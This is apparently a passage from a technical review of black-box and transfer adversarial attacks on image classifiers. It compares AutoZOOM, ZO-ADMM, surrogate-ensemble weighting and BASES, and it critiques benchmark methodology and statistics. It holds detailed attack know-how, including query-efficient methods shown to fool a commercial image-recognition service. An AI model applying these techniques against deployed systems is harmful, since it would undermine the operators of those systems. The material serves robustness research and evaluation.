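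On ImageNet, AutoZOOM made Inception-v3 output the chosen label for all 50 test images and needed an average of about 14,000 queries to first succeed. ZOO succeeded on 76% and needed 2.2 million. Very little of this difference can be due to the penalty weight, because Tu and colleagues gave ZOO the same rule for adjusting it. Both attacks also searched over a small perturbation and enlarged it, so AutoZOOM's saving in queries comes mainly from probing all pixels at once, as NES does. When it searched over a full-size perturbation instead, AutoZOOM failed on ImageNet within 200,000 queries. Tu and colleagues also report that resetting λ lowered the distortion for every method they tried, but they give no figures for runs without the reset.

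### Splitting the loss from the distortion

AutoZOOM estimates the gradient of the whole sum from queries, including the distortion term. This is wasteful, since an attacker can calculate the gradient of ‖δ‖₂² exactly without asking the target anything. ZO-ADMM, which Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization*, introduced, handles the two terms separately. It gives the distortion its own copy z of the perturbation and requires the copies to agree:

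minimize f(x + δ) + γ‖z‖₂² subject to z = δ

Each iteration has three steps, in which u records the accumulated disagreement between z and δ, and ρ sets how strongly they pull together:

1. Multiply δ − u/ρ by ρ/(ρ + 2γ) and clip the result to the budget and the valid pixel range. This is the new z, and it costs no queries.
2. Estimate the gradient ĝ of the attack loss alone from 20 random directions, and set δ to (ηδ + ρz + u − ĝ)/(η + ρ), where η limits the size of the step.
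3. Add ρ(z − δ) to u.

The weight γ appears only in the factor by which the first step shrinks the perturbation, but the attacker still has to tune the balance, now with two constants, γ and ρ. The settings differed between datasets. With ρ = 10 and γ = 1 on MNIST, the first step shrinks the perturbation by 17%. The reduction is 1% on CIFAR-10, with ρ = 2,000 and γ = 10, and 0.2% on ImageNet, with ρ = 1,000 and γ = 1.

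In targeted attacks on MNIST, ZO-ADMM needed an average of 494 queries to first succeed, compared with 12,161 for ZOO, and both ended with an L2 distortion of 1.98. On CIFAR-10 it needed 421 queries compared with ZOO's 9,982, but its distortion was higher, at 0.417 compared with 0.361. At equal distortion, it used about a third as many queries as AutoZOOM on all three datasets, for example 16,390 compared with 43,547 on ImageNet. These comparisons don't show how much the splitting contributed, because the attacks also differ in how they estimate gradients and take steps.

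The number of queries before the first success can be a misleading measure. A variant called BO-ADMM builds a statistical model of the attack loss and chooses each query where that model predicts the most improvement. It needed only 52 queries on MNIST. But its perturbations were almost four times as large as ZO-ADMM's, and it succeeded on 87% of attempts, compared with 98.3% for ZO-ADMM.

Splitting the terms makes it easy to change the distortion measure, because only the first step depends on it. On MNIST, ZO-ADMM succeeded every time with each of three measures. Penalizing the L2 norm gave an L2 distortion of 1.93 and changed 483 pixels on average. Penalizing the number of changed pixels reduced that number to 18.5 but raised the L2 distortion to 9.72.

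An attacker who sees only labels can minimize the L2 norm first and the number of changed pixels second, which avoids the need for a penalty weight. In *L_p-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) use three quarters of the queries to find a perturbation with a small L2 norm, and the rest to find pixels they can restore while keeping the image misclassified. With 4,000 queries on ResNet-50, this lowered the median L2 distortion from 5.71 to 4.76 and left 29% of pixels unchanged. The division of queries partly replaces the weight, since using more of them in the first stage leaves more pixels changed.

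### Penalties that change with the loss

AutoZOOM changes its weight on a schedule. A penalty can also depend directly on how well the current image fools the target. Kfir, Sarafian and colleagues (2025), in *EvoGrad*, use a switch that moves smoothly from 0 to 1 as the cross-entropy of the true class rises past a threshold τ:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(J − τ)))

With b = 5 and τ = 2, s is 0.007 at a cross-entropy of 1, 0.5 at 2 and 0.993 at 3. The reward for a higher cross-entropy grows exponentially while s is near 0 but only logarithmically once s is near 1, which resembles a smoothed hinge. Near 1, the attack therefore gains little from further confidence and can focus on reducing the distortion, which Kfir and colleagues measure as mean squared error.

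However, the published formula seems to contain a sign error. Past the threshold, its distortion term is minus a power of the mean squared error. Because the attack minimizes the total, this would reward larger changes. With a plus sign, the term would match the accompanying explanation.

Kfir and colleagues used this penalty with several optimizers, which all reduced the target's accuracy to 2% but produced very different amounts of distortion. CMA, an evolutionary method that samples candidates from a normal distribution and adapts its shape, ended with a mean squared error of 0.05 after 20 minutes. EvoGrad, which trains a small network to predict the gradient from past queries, reached 0.001 in six hours. Starting EvoGrad from CMA's result gave the same error in three hours. For 8-bit images, errors of 0.05 and 0.001 correspond to root-mean-square changes of about 57 and 8 levels.

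The experiment shows that two optimizers can differ fiftyfold in mean squared error under the same penalty. It had no run with a fixed weight, so it cannot show whether the changing penalty helped.

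## Weighting several surrogate networks in one loss

An attacker who has several surrogates must decide how much weight to give each one in the loss. Dong and colleagues explain that several surrogates should work better than one because a perturbation that fools many networks probably exploits a weakness they share, and an unseen target is likely to share it too.

The first-order formula for transfer gives a rough size for the gain. Suppose K surrogate gradients have equal length, and each has a cosine of c with the target's gradient and r with every other surrogate's. Their average then has a cosine with the target's gradient of

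c · √( K / (1 + (K − 1)r) )

If each surrogate's gradient has a cosine c of 0.03 with the target's gradient, and any two surrogates' gradients have a cosine r of 0.03 with each other, both within the range that Liu and colleagues measured, then averaging four surrogates raises the cosine with the target to 0.057 and averaging twenty raises it to 0.107. The cosine rises because the parts of the gradient specific to each network partly cancel in the average. Surrogates with more similar gradients help less. If r were 0.5 and c still 0.03, no number of surrogates could raise the cosine above about 0.042.

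### Probabilities, logits or losses

With weights wₖ that add up to 1, the attacker can combine the networks at three points:

- probabilities: J = −log Σₖ wₖ pₖ(y)
- logits: J is the cross-entropy computed from the averaged logits Σₖ wₖ zₖ
- losses: J = Σₖ wₖ Jₖ

Liu and colleagues introduced the first version of this weighted loss. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives their objective with a distortion penalty λ‖x′ − x‖, but Liu and colleagues set λ to zero in their experiments because their optimizer started at the original image and stayed near it without the penalty.

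The three versions differ in how hard they push on each network. Take two equally weighted surrogates that know only "cat" and "dog". The attack has already fooled A, which gives "cat" a probability of 0.01, but not B, which still gives it 0.9. If pₖ is network k's probability for the class in the loss, the derivative with respect to that class's logit in network k has the size

- probabilities: wₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) / Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ
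- logits: wₖ(1 − p), where p comes from the averaged logits and is the same for every network
- losses: wₖ(1 − pₖ)

The table gives the share of the total push that goes to B, the network that still needs it.

| Combined at | Untargeted (raise the loss for "cat") | Targeted (lower the loss for "dog") |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 90% | 90% |
| Logits | 50% | 50% |
| Losses | 9% | 99% |

Averaging the losses is therefore a poor choice for an untargeted attack with cross-entropy but a good one for a targeted attack. Averaging the probabilities works well here only because B's prediction is not very confident. If B gave "cat" a probability of 0.9999, its share would drop to 1% in both kinds of attack. These shares are measured at the logits, so a network whose logits are more sensitive to the pixels still has more influence on the final gradient.

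Dong and colleagues compared the three versions in untargeted MI-FGSM attacks. They attacked three equally weighted surrogates together and tested the adversarial examples on a fourth network. The second column gives the best result from any one of the three surrogates.

| Held-out network | Best single surrogate | Losses | Probabilities | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 69.8 | 81.9 | 83.3 | 87.9 |
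| Inception-v4 | 62.1 | 72.5 | 77.4 | 81.2 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 54.9 | 70.8 | 73.9 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 50.6 | 65.2 | 67.0 | 69.6 |

Every combination beats the best single surrogate by at least 10 points, and averaging the logits always works best. Dong and colleagues suggest that this is because logits preserve finer detail about the predictions. The unequal push in the first table seems a more specific explanation, at least for why averaging the losses works worst.

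It would also explain why *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) found that averaged losses did as well as the other two versions or better. Its attacks were targeted and mainly used the margin loss. With a confidence margin of zero, that loss is flat for any network that already favours the target. If A favours the target, "dog", by 4.6 logits and B favours "cat" by 2.2, only B contributes to the gradient of the summed losses. Averaging the logits instead puts "dog" ahead by 1.2, so the loss goes flat too early, while B still classifies the image as a cat.

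### Adaptive weights and variance reduction

Weights can correct an unhelpful split of the push between networks. In the untargeted example with averaged losses, giving B a weight of 0.9 raises its share from 9% to 48%. Dong and colleagues chose some unequal weights by hand for a 2017 competition, where they won both the targeted and untargeted contests. For small targeted perturbations, they gave an adversarially trained network twice the weight of an ordinary one. They don't report how equal weights would have performed.

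Newer attacks choose the weights automatically. AdaEA adjusts each surrogate's weight during the attack and reduces the differences between their gradients. SMER perturbs the image with one surrogate after another in random batches and uses reinforcement learning to set the weights.

SVRE leaves the weights alone and corrects the gradients, borrowing a method called stochastic variance reduction. At a reference image, the attack computes the average gradient over all surrogates. It then takes small steps, each with one randomly chosen surrogate k, and uses

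gradient of k here − gradient of k at the reference + average gradient at the reference

If surrogate k's gradient for some pixel value is 0.7 at the reference and 0.6 after a step, and the average gradient at the reference is 0.2, the corrected value is 0.6 − (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.1. The subtraction removes most of what is specific to surrogate k and keeps the change since the reference.

### The benchmark with and without the surrogates

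In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues ran these attacks on ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 at once as surrogates. Their published averages include those four networks, so the table adds averages over the other nine columns (four transformers and five defenses). CWA searches for flat regions where the optima of different surrogates lie close together. MBA fine-tunes a surrogate once and samples many variants of its weights.

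| Attack | Untargeted, published | Untargeted, unseen only | Targeted, published | Targeted, unseen only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 66.8 | 52.2 | 26.2 | 0.3 |
| AdaEA | 67.1 | 52.6 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| SVRE | 66.2 | 51.4 | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| SMER | 65.3 | 51.7 | – | – |
| CWA | 59.7 | 43.2 | – | – |
| MBA | 74.1 | 63.0 | 40.5 | 24.5 |

Wang and colleagues' untargeted results contradict their conclusion that SVRE, AdaEA, CWA and SMER outperform equal weighting. SVRE, CWA and SMER score below it, whether or not the surrogates are counted. AdaEA leads by 0.4 points on unseen networks, which is a tie with 1,000 images. Most of that lead comes from a single defense, the HGD denoiser, and AdaEA does no better than equal weighting on the four transformers.

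MBA does better than a plain average, leading by 11 points, but it does so by adding more varied surrogates. Throughout the benchmark, the choice of networks matters far more than their weights. MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone averages 27.7% over the same nine columns, so adding three more surrogates nearly doubles the rate. DRA, which fine-tunes ResNet-50 to bring its gradients closer to those of the data distribution, reaches 82.2% with that one network.

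In targeted attacks, nearly all of equal weighting's 26.2% average comes from success on the surrogates. SVRE has a much lower published average but transfers better, although about half of its total on unseen networks comes from one image purifier. These runs are a weak test of the weights because some attacks mostly failed even on their own surrogates. After 300 steps with full access to the gradients, SVRE produced the chosen label for only 9.2% of images on ResNet-50, and AdaEA for 0.5% on VGG-16. Unsuitable settings or a fault in the code probably caused these failures.

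Equal weighting also gives an odd result, 40.4% on VGG-16 and about 99% on the other three surrogates. Averaging logits could cause this, because the average can favor the target class even when one of the four networks does not. The low transfer probably has more to do with the benchmark's use of plain MI-FGSM, without the random resizing that greatly improved Zhao and colleagues' targeted attacks. The loss may matter too, since the logit loss on ResNet-50 alone averages 8.4% over the nine columns for unseen models, well above the four-surrogate attack.

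### Using queries to set the weights

A few queries to the target can show which weights work on it. The attack that Cai and colleagues propose, BASES, has two nested steps. The inner step fixes the weights and runs ten sign-gradient steps on the weighted sum of the surrogates' margin losses. The outer step changes the weights:

1. Start with equal weights, build an image and query the target. Stop if it gives the chosen label.
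2. Pick one surrogate. Make one set of weights with its weight raised by 0.005 and another with it lowered by 0.005, and rescale both sets to add up to 1.
3. Run the inner step for each set and query the target with both images.
4. Keep the weights and the perturbation that give the lower loss on the target, and go back to step 2 with another surrogate.

With twenty surrogates, the search covers twenty weights instead of every pixel value. Cai and colleagues compared BASES with three other attacks that use surrogates to guide queries, all within a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives targeted success rates, with the average number of queries in brackets. BASES used at most 50 queries per image and the others at most 500.

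| Attack | Numbers searched | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODS | 1,000 | 49.0% (261) | 49.7% (266) | 42.7% (270) |
| TREMBA | 1,568 | 89.2% (92) | 90.5% (70) | 85.1% (100) |
| GFCS | 1,000 | 89.1% (101) | 95.2% (76) | 92.9% (86) |
| BASES | 20 | 95.9% (3.0) | 99.4% (1.8) | 99.7% (1.8) |

Much of this success comes before the weights change. On DenseNet-121, the first image, made with equal weights, produced the chosen label 75.5% of the time. The rest needed about four queries each on average. In untargeted attacks, the first image succeeded more than 94% of the time. The surrogates also included close relatives of all three targets, such as VGG-16, DenseNet-161 and ResNeXt-101.

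On VGG-19, success rose from 54% at the first query to 96% after 50, but the new weights may not explain all of the gain. The algorithm passes the best perturbation on to the next round, so each round apparently adds ten more steps to the attack, and earlier experiments showed that extra steps help targeted attacks considerably. The results barely changed when Cai and colleagues varied the size of the weight change from 0.001 to 0.02, shuffled the surrogates, or replaced the queries with exact gradients of the target's loss. All of these results would be expected if most of the gain came from the extra steps. A run with fixed equal weights and the same number of steps would show whether it did.

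BASES also uses more computation to reduce the number of queries. Building one image took about 18 seconds with twenty surrogates and 2.4 seconds with four on the same graphics card. On Google's image-recognition service, BASES changed the top label for 91% of images with 2.9 queries on average. However, *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) found that it seldom succeeds against strongly defended networks.

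### Surrogate gradients as search directions

Other attacks keep searching over the image and use surrogates to guide the search. GFCS tries the gradient direction of one surrogate at a time on the target. If none helps, it switches to ODS, which uses surrogates to find perturbations that change the outputs in varied ways. P-RGF combines a surrogate's gradient with random directions to estimate the target's gradient. TREMBA trains an image generator on the surrogates and searches over the generator's input.

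Even a poorly aligned surrogate can save many queries. By the formula for random-direction estimates, an NES attack on Inception-v3 needs about 240 random directions, or 480 queries, to reach a cosine of 0.03 with the true gradient. A surrogate's gradient may have that cosine without any queries to the target. The attacker then uses each query to test whether the direction works, so a misleading surrogate wastes queries but need not make the attack fail.

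Cai and colleagues attribute their advantage over GFCS to using all the surrogates for every query. GFCS had the same twenty surrogates, but the attacks also differ in step size. GFCS moves in steps of 0.005 and needs at least a dozen steps to use up the perturbation budget, while the first BASES image already uses it up. The comparison with TREMBA is less even, because TREMBA's generator was trained on only four surrogates. When BASES also used four, it was still ahead for the first few queries, but TREMBA could overtake it with more queries.

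A search over pixels can be inefficient even when it starts from a good image. Cai and colleagues took the images that had failed on DenseNet-121 after the first query and continued with the Square Attack for up to 500 queries. The attack succeeded on only 33.9% of these images.

### Training the surrogate on the target's answers

BASES needs networks that someone has already trained for the target's task. An attacker can instead use queries to improve the surrogate, as in MCG, an attack described in *BlackboxBench* (2023) that fine-tunes its surrogate on past queries. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, go further and prove that such an attack must succeed under certain conditions. Their attack works on one image at a time:

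1. Query the target with 300 images: the one under attack and its nearest neighbours among 10,000 others.
2. Train a ResNet-18 on the target's answers.
3. Attack this surrogate with MI-FGSM and query the target with the result.
4. Stop if the target gives the same wrong label. Otherwise, add the image and the target's label to the training set, shrink the search region around the latest attempt, and go back to step 2.

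The new region extends at most t times the distance between the last two attempts, with t = 0.99. The proof assumes that the surrogate reproduces every label in its training set, that half its lead over the next class always exceeds some m, and that no change of size s in the pixels can move its scores by more than G·s. It also assumes that MI-FGSM fools the surrogate in every round. If the first region has radius R, the attack then succeeds after at most about

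ln(G·R/m) / ln(1/t) rounds

After that many rounds, two successive attempts are so close together that the surrogate must give them the same label. This label is wrong, because the later attempt fools the surrogate. The surrogate has also learned the target's label for the earlier attempt, so the target must have given that attempt the same wrong label.

The theorem depends mainly on its last assumption, which fails if the target labels the whole region correctly. The surrogate then learns only correct labels there, and once the region is small enough, nothing in it can fool the surrogate. The theorem therefore does not guarantee an adversarial example for a robust target. Chistyakova and Pautov say they hope to weaken this assumption.

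The number of rounds can also exceed the query limit. In the experiments, R was 0.125. If each of the 150,528 derivatives of a score had size 0.001, G would be about 150, and with m = 0.25 the bound would be 430 rounds. The limit on ImageNet was 500 queries, and the first step used 300 of them, leaving 200.

The attack nevertheless fooled ResNet-50 on all 100 test images when it saw only labels, using 488 queries on average. HopSkipJump also succeeded on every image with about 500 queries, but the version that minimizes the largest pixel change averaged 0.361 on that measure, compared with 0.153 for Contract and Conquer. The 0.153 average exceeds the stated radius of 0.125, so some runs must have searched a wider region. This average corresponds to 39 levels out of 255, more than twice the usual budget of 16.

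## How to test whether one loss is better than another

A fair test of two losses uses the same surrogate weights, images, number of steps, update rule and perturbation budget for both. Published comparisons often contain mismatches that are harder to spot than a budget more than twice the usual size. In a fair test, researchers also save the altered images as ordinary files, try them on several families of target network, leave the surrogate out of the average, and report how much of the difference could be due to chance.

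### Holding the rest of the attack fixed

Changing only the surrogate can change which loss transfers better. When Weng and colleagues attacked DenseNet-121, cross-entropy at a temperature of 5 had a higher success rate than the logit loss with ResNet-50 as the surrogate (77.8% against 71.8%), but a lower one with VGG-16 (7.8% against 13.9%).

The result of a comparison can also depend on the surrogate's weights, even when its architecture stays the same. Djilani and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 with examples made on a wide 101-layer ResNet, which had either ordinary or adversarially trained weights. With the ordinary weights, adding random resizing and padding to MI-FGSM raised the success rate from 51.6% to 66.0%. With the adversarially trained weights, the two attacks had similar success rates, 16.0% and 15.3%. Both attacks used cross-entropy, but a new loss could lose its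 advantage in the same way.

This is why Wang and colleagues specify the newer, more robust pretrained ResNet weights, which the software library torchvision loads with the setting "DEFAULT". That setting follows the library's current recommendation, which can change, so researchers should also name the exact version.

In Zhao and colleagues' ensemble test, the ranking of the losses changed with the number of steps: the Poincaré loss led cross-entropy after 20 steps but trailed it after 100. Attacks also differ in how much computation they need for the same number of steps. In ten steps, MI-FGSM runs the surrogate 10 times, VMI-FGSM 60 times, and Admix, which blends other photographs into the image before computing each gradient, 150 times.

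Djilani and colleagues give these counts, and their results show why the counts matter. At a budget of 16/255 and ten steps, Admix fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 98.3% of images, compared with 94.6% for the attack with random resizing. Given 50 steps, the resizing attack reached 99.2% with a third of Admix's computation. Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report how much computation their attacks use, because many recent attacks transfer better by averaging gradients over many copies of the image.

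A loss can also score higher because its attack uses a better update rule or extra image transformations. In the 2026 benchmark, the feature loss FIA scores 40.2% on Inception-v3 and cross-entropy scores 37.4% when both use plain MI-FGSM. Adding random resizing and padding to the cross-entropy attack raises its score to 57.1%. If only one of the two losses were tested with this addition, the difference in their scores would be mostly due to the resizing and padding.

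Weak baselines cause a similar problem. Wang and colleagues found that several attacks published after VMI-FGSM perform worse than it. Two of them, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, average 36.3% and 39.9%, against 52.7% for VMI-FGSM, so their inventors could report progress only by comparing them with weaker attacks.

Finally, which attack does better can depend on the perturbation budget. Djilani and colleagues tested attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50. At 4/255, the attack with random resizing succeeded 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for VNI-FGSM, a relative of VMI-FGSM that looks one step ahead. At 8/255, VNI-FGSM did better, with 90.1% to 87.1%. The tests used 5,000 images, so neither gap is likely to be due to chance. Testing at a single budget therefore can't establish that one attack is better in general, and a plot of success rate against budget is more informative.

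### Saved files and the definition of success

Attacks produce fractional pixel values, but ordinary image files store only whole numbers. Wang and colleagues note that several studies test images with the fractional values, and they recommend saving the images as PNG or JPG before testing.

Rounding probably matters little for an attack with a budget of 16 levels, but it could matter a great deal for one that minimizes distortion. The Carlini–Wagner attack on Inception-v3 had a mean L2 distortion of 0.37. If that were spread evenly over the network's 268,203 input values, each value would change by 0.18 of a level, and rounding would erase every change. The real changes are uneven, so some would survive. But if a loss does better only because its attack stops just past the decision boundary, it could easily do worse once the images are saved. The benchmark doesn't compare results before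 and after rounding, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

PNG preserves whole-number pixel values exactly, while JPG discards fine detail and so probably favours smooth perturbations. A comparison should use the same format for both losses and, if that format is JPG, state the compression setting.

Studies also count success differently. The benchmark includes images that the target mislabels without any attack, whereas Djilani and colleagues count an image only if the attack changes the target's own label. This choice rarely changes which of two losses does better on a given target, but it makes success rates hard to compare across papers.

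### Averages that hide a reversal

Including the surrogate in an average favors attacks that overfit to it. In the benchmark's targeted tests, SU averages 10.8% and IDAA, which mixes local regions of several altered images, averages 8.7%. But SU reaches 100% on the surrogate, ResNet-50, while IDAA reaches 34.3%. Over the other twelve columns, IDAA averages 6.6% and SU 3.4%. Excluding the surrogates also reversed the order of SVRE and equal weighting in the targeted ensemble tests.

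Which method scores higher can also depend on the mix of targets. TIM, which smooths the gradient so that the perturbation still works when the image shifts slightly, does worse than plain MI-FGSM on the benchmark's seven ordinary targets, averaging 31.1% against 34.3%, but better on the five defenses, averaging 37.7% against 31.5%. Reporting separate averages for convolutional networks, transformers and defended networks keeps the mix from determining the ranking.

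### How much of a difference is chance

A success rate measured on n images has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the true rate, and about 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of it. The table shows what this means for a rate of 20%.

| Images | Standard error (points) | 95% range (points either way) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.9 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

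The ImageNet tests of Zarzecki and Arabas seem to have used about 20 images. With that many, an observed rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate from roughly 6% to 44%. (This range comes from an exact calculation because the formula is inaccurate for such small samples.) Two rates near 20%, each measured on a separate set of 1,000 images, would have to differ by about 3.5 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

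Two losses tested on the same photographs can be compared more precisely, because only the images on which they disagree matter. If loss A succeeds alone on b images and loss B succeeds alone on c, the difference between their success rates is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

Suppose attacks using loss A succeed on 22% of 1,000 images and attacks using loss B succeed on 20%. If only A succeeds on 30 images and only B succeeds on 10, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 2.0 ± 1.2 percentage points, and A is probably better. If those counts are 130 and 110, the interval is 2.0 ± 3.0 points, which includes zero, so either loss could be better. The success rates are the same in both cases, so researchers would have to publish more than percentages. They would need to give the result for each image, or at least the number of images on which only A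 succeeds and the number on which only B does.

Repeating an attack with different random seeds measures only the variation that comes from the attack's random choices. Djilani and colleagues ran each attack with three seeds and report a spread of zero for MI-FGSM, which makes no random choices. Its success rate could still change by more than a percentage point with a different set of 5,000 photographs, and by an unknown amount with a retrained surrogate.

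### Networks trained to resist attack

Most tests of losses use undefended targets. Djilani and colleagues also attacked nine defended networks, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs and a perturbation budget of 4/255. One of their strongest attacks on an undefended network was LGV, which trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate, saves its weights along the way, and attacks the saved versions in turn.

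LGV fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 87.39% of images, but it fooled a ResNet-18 that another team had adversarially trained in 2020 on only 2.17%. The targets' different depths can't explain the drop, because LGV's success rate also fell from 90.11% to under 3% in an earlier experiment where both the ordinary and the defended target were ResNet-50s.

Adversarial examples can be common even when few transfer. On the defended ResNet-18, AutoAttack, a standard set of mostly white-box attacks, succeeded on 50.5% of images, so LGV missed nearly all the examples that exist within the perturbation budget. The Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, found more than LGV did, with 20.6% success in up to 1,000 queries.

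Djilani and colleagues then switched to adversarially trained surrogates. The table gives success rates in percent, with ordinary surrogates before the slash and robust ones after it. Swin-L, a large transformer trained with heavy data augmentation, is the strongest defence they tested. Ghost randomly changes the surrogate's shortcut connections at each step, and BASES adjusts the weight given to each of several surrogates by querying the target.

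| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Defended ResNet-18 | Defended Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.6 / 16.0 | 1.0 / 12.4 | 0.5 / 8.9 |
| Ghost | 49.4 / 18.0 | 1.1 / 14.2 | 0.5 / 8.2 |
| LGV | 87.4 / 81.3 | 2.2 / 2.8 | 1.1 / 1.6 |
| BASES | 81.1 / 17.9 | 2.4 / 12.0 | 1.3 / 12.5 |

Robust surrogates improved transfer to robust targets but reduced transfer to the ordinary target by 35 points, averaged over eleven attacks. They also changed which attack did better. LGV beat Ghost on the defended ResNet-18 with ordinary surrogates but did far worse than Ghost with robust ones.

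LGV's extra training explains this, because it in effect turned the robust surrogate back into an ordinary one. Ten networks that LGV sampled from the robust surrogate had no robust accuracy left, while ten that Ghost sampled kept 51.5% on average.

The best result against Swin-L, 12.5% for BASES, may overstate the attack's strength. One of its robust surrogates was Swin-B, a smaller network of the same design that the same team had trained. An attacker who didn't know the target probably wouldn't have a surrogate so similar to it.

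To explain the pattern, Djilani and colleagues measured the cosine between the cross-entropy gradients of each surrogate and each target, averaged over 1,000 photographs. The gradients of robust targets were better aligned with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the models differed greatly in architecture and size. The first-order formula for transfer predicts that better alignment raises success rates. If a loss is tested only by attacking robust targets from an ordinary surrogate, the gradients are poorly aligned, and too few attacks may succeed to distinguish it from other losses.

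### A disagreement about robust surrogates

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found in *Defense That Attacks* that attacks made on adversarially trained surrogates transfer better to ordinary targets too. They adversarially trained 36 architectures with a perturbation budget of only 2/255. They tested transfer on 2,000 photographs, from four small surrogates to eight larger targets, using an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. Their attack, MIG, follows gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the current one, and they gave it a perturbation budget of 16/255.

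The table shows the targets' average accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Images | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.3 | 64.3 |
| Made on ordinary surrogates | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Made on adversarially trained surrogates | 26.6 | 13.2 |

Attacks from robust surrogates cut the accuracy of robust targets by four fifths, while attacks from ordinary surrogates cut it by only a quarter. This agrees with the results of Djilani and colleagues. The results for ordinary targets contradict theirs, because robust surrogates do 6 points better than ordinary ones here but much worse in their study.

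Part of the explanation may be that the surrogate and target had similar architectures. Djilani and colleagues had only one ordinary target, a ResNet-50, and their ordinary surrogate for most attacks was also a ResNet. Awad and colleagues publish results for each pair, and their ordinary surrogates also produced stronger attacks on closely related targets. Attacks from an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8.5%, compared with 12.0% for attacks from a robust DenseNet-121. The ordinary surrogate was also more effective in the EfficientNet and ViT pairs, by 8.6 and 5.6 percentage points.

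The strength of the adversarial training also differs. A network trained against changes of 2/255 is only mildly robust, and may be similar enough to ordinary networks to be a good surrogate for both kinds of target. Djilani and colleagues, who used very robust networks, cite earlier work on mild adversarial training and regard it as complementary to their own. The fourfold difference in attack budget could also contribute. An experiment that changed one of these factors at a time would show which ones matter.

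Awad and colleagues attribute the better transfer to the features that robust networks learn. In a photograph of an ostrich, their robust DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. This fits the shared-features explanation, although a few heat maps are weak evidence for it. They also warn that widespread adversarial training could make networks more vulnerable to transferred attacks, since each robust network is a good surrogate for attacking the others.

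### How the loss compares with the surrogate

The 2026 benchmark allows a rough comparison between changing the loss and changing the surrogate. The distribution-relevant attack (DRA) changes the surrogate by retraining ResNet-50 before attacking it. The retraining teaches the network to classify images correctly and to have input gradients that match the direction in which real images of a class become more common. An attack that uses these gradients moves the image away from real examples of its class, which is likely to affect other accurate networks too.

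DRA averages 86.4%, higher than every loss that Wang and colleagues tried on an ordinary ResNet-50. The table leaves out the ResNet-50 column and adds two attacks that change neither the loss nor the surrogate's weights. The last column shows results for an adversarially trained network.

| What changes | Attack | Mean without ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | MI-FGSM with cross-entropy | 33.1 | 40.6 |
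| Loss | FIA | 36.2 | 41.1 |
| Loss | BFA | 68.9 | 44.6 |
| Search | MEF | 75.7 | 47.6 |
| Image transformations | OPS | 90.4 | 60.9 |
| Surrogate | DRA | 85.8 | 70.8 |

Retraining the surrogate (DRA) raises the average by 53 points, and the best change of loss (BFA) raises it by 36. The gap is wider on the adversarially trained target, where DRA gains 30 points and BFA gains 4, and widest on the defense that votes over noisy copies of the image, where DRA gains 58 and BFA gains 6.

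An attacker can combine these methods, so the comparison doesn't rank them as alternatives. They also have different requirements, since DRA needs training data and a round of retraining, while OPS computes many gradients for each image. The comparison still matters for testing losses because BFA's advantage may come from correcting faults in the gradients of an ordinary ResNet-50, and BFA might have little to correct on a surrogate without those faults. Running each loss on both an ordinary and a retrained surrogate would show whether the benefits of the loss and the retraining add together.

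### Choosing test networks by similarity

No test can cover every network an attacker might use as a surrogate. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose a way for an organization to choose a few representative surrogates when estimating the risk to its own network. They measure the similarity of two networks by centered kernel alignment (CKA), which runs the same inputs through both and compares which inputs each represents as alike. A score of 1 means that these patterns of similarity match completely.

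The organization would test attacks from at least three surrogates, and preferably five or more. At least one should have a CKA score of about 0.55 or more with the target, and at least one a score of about 0.35 or less. Most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57, so these thresholds select surrogates at the high and low ends of the normal range. A regression on the results would estimate the overall risk.

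Cox and Bunzel report no experiments and don't specify the regression, so we don't know how accurate such an estimate is. Their method also requires the target's internal activations, which a black-box attacker doesn't have. Defenders do have them, as do researchers who compare losses, usually, so these researchers could choose targets by measured similarity instead of by architecture name. They would first need to check that CKA detects the difference between ordinary and adversarial training, because the type of training changed success rates in these experiments far more than network size did.
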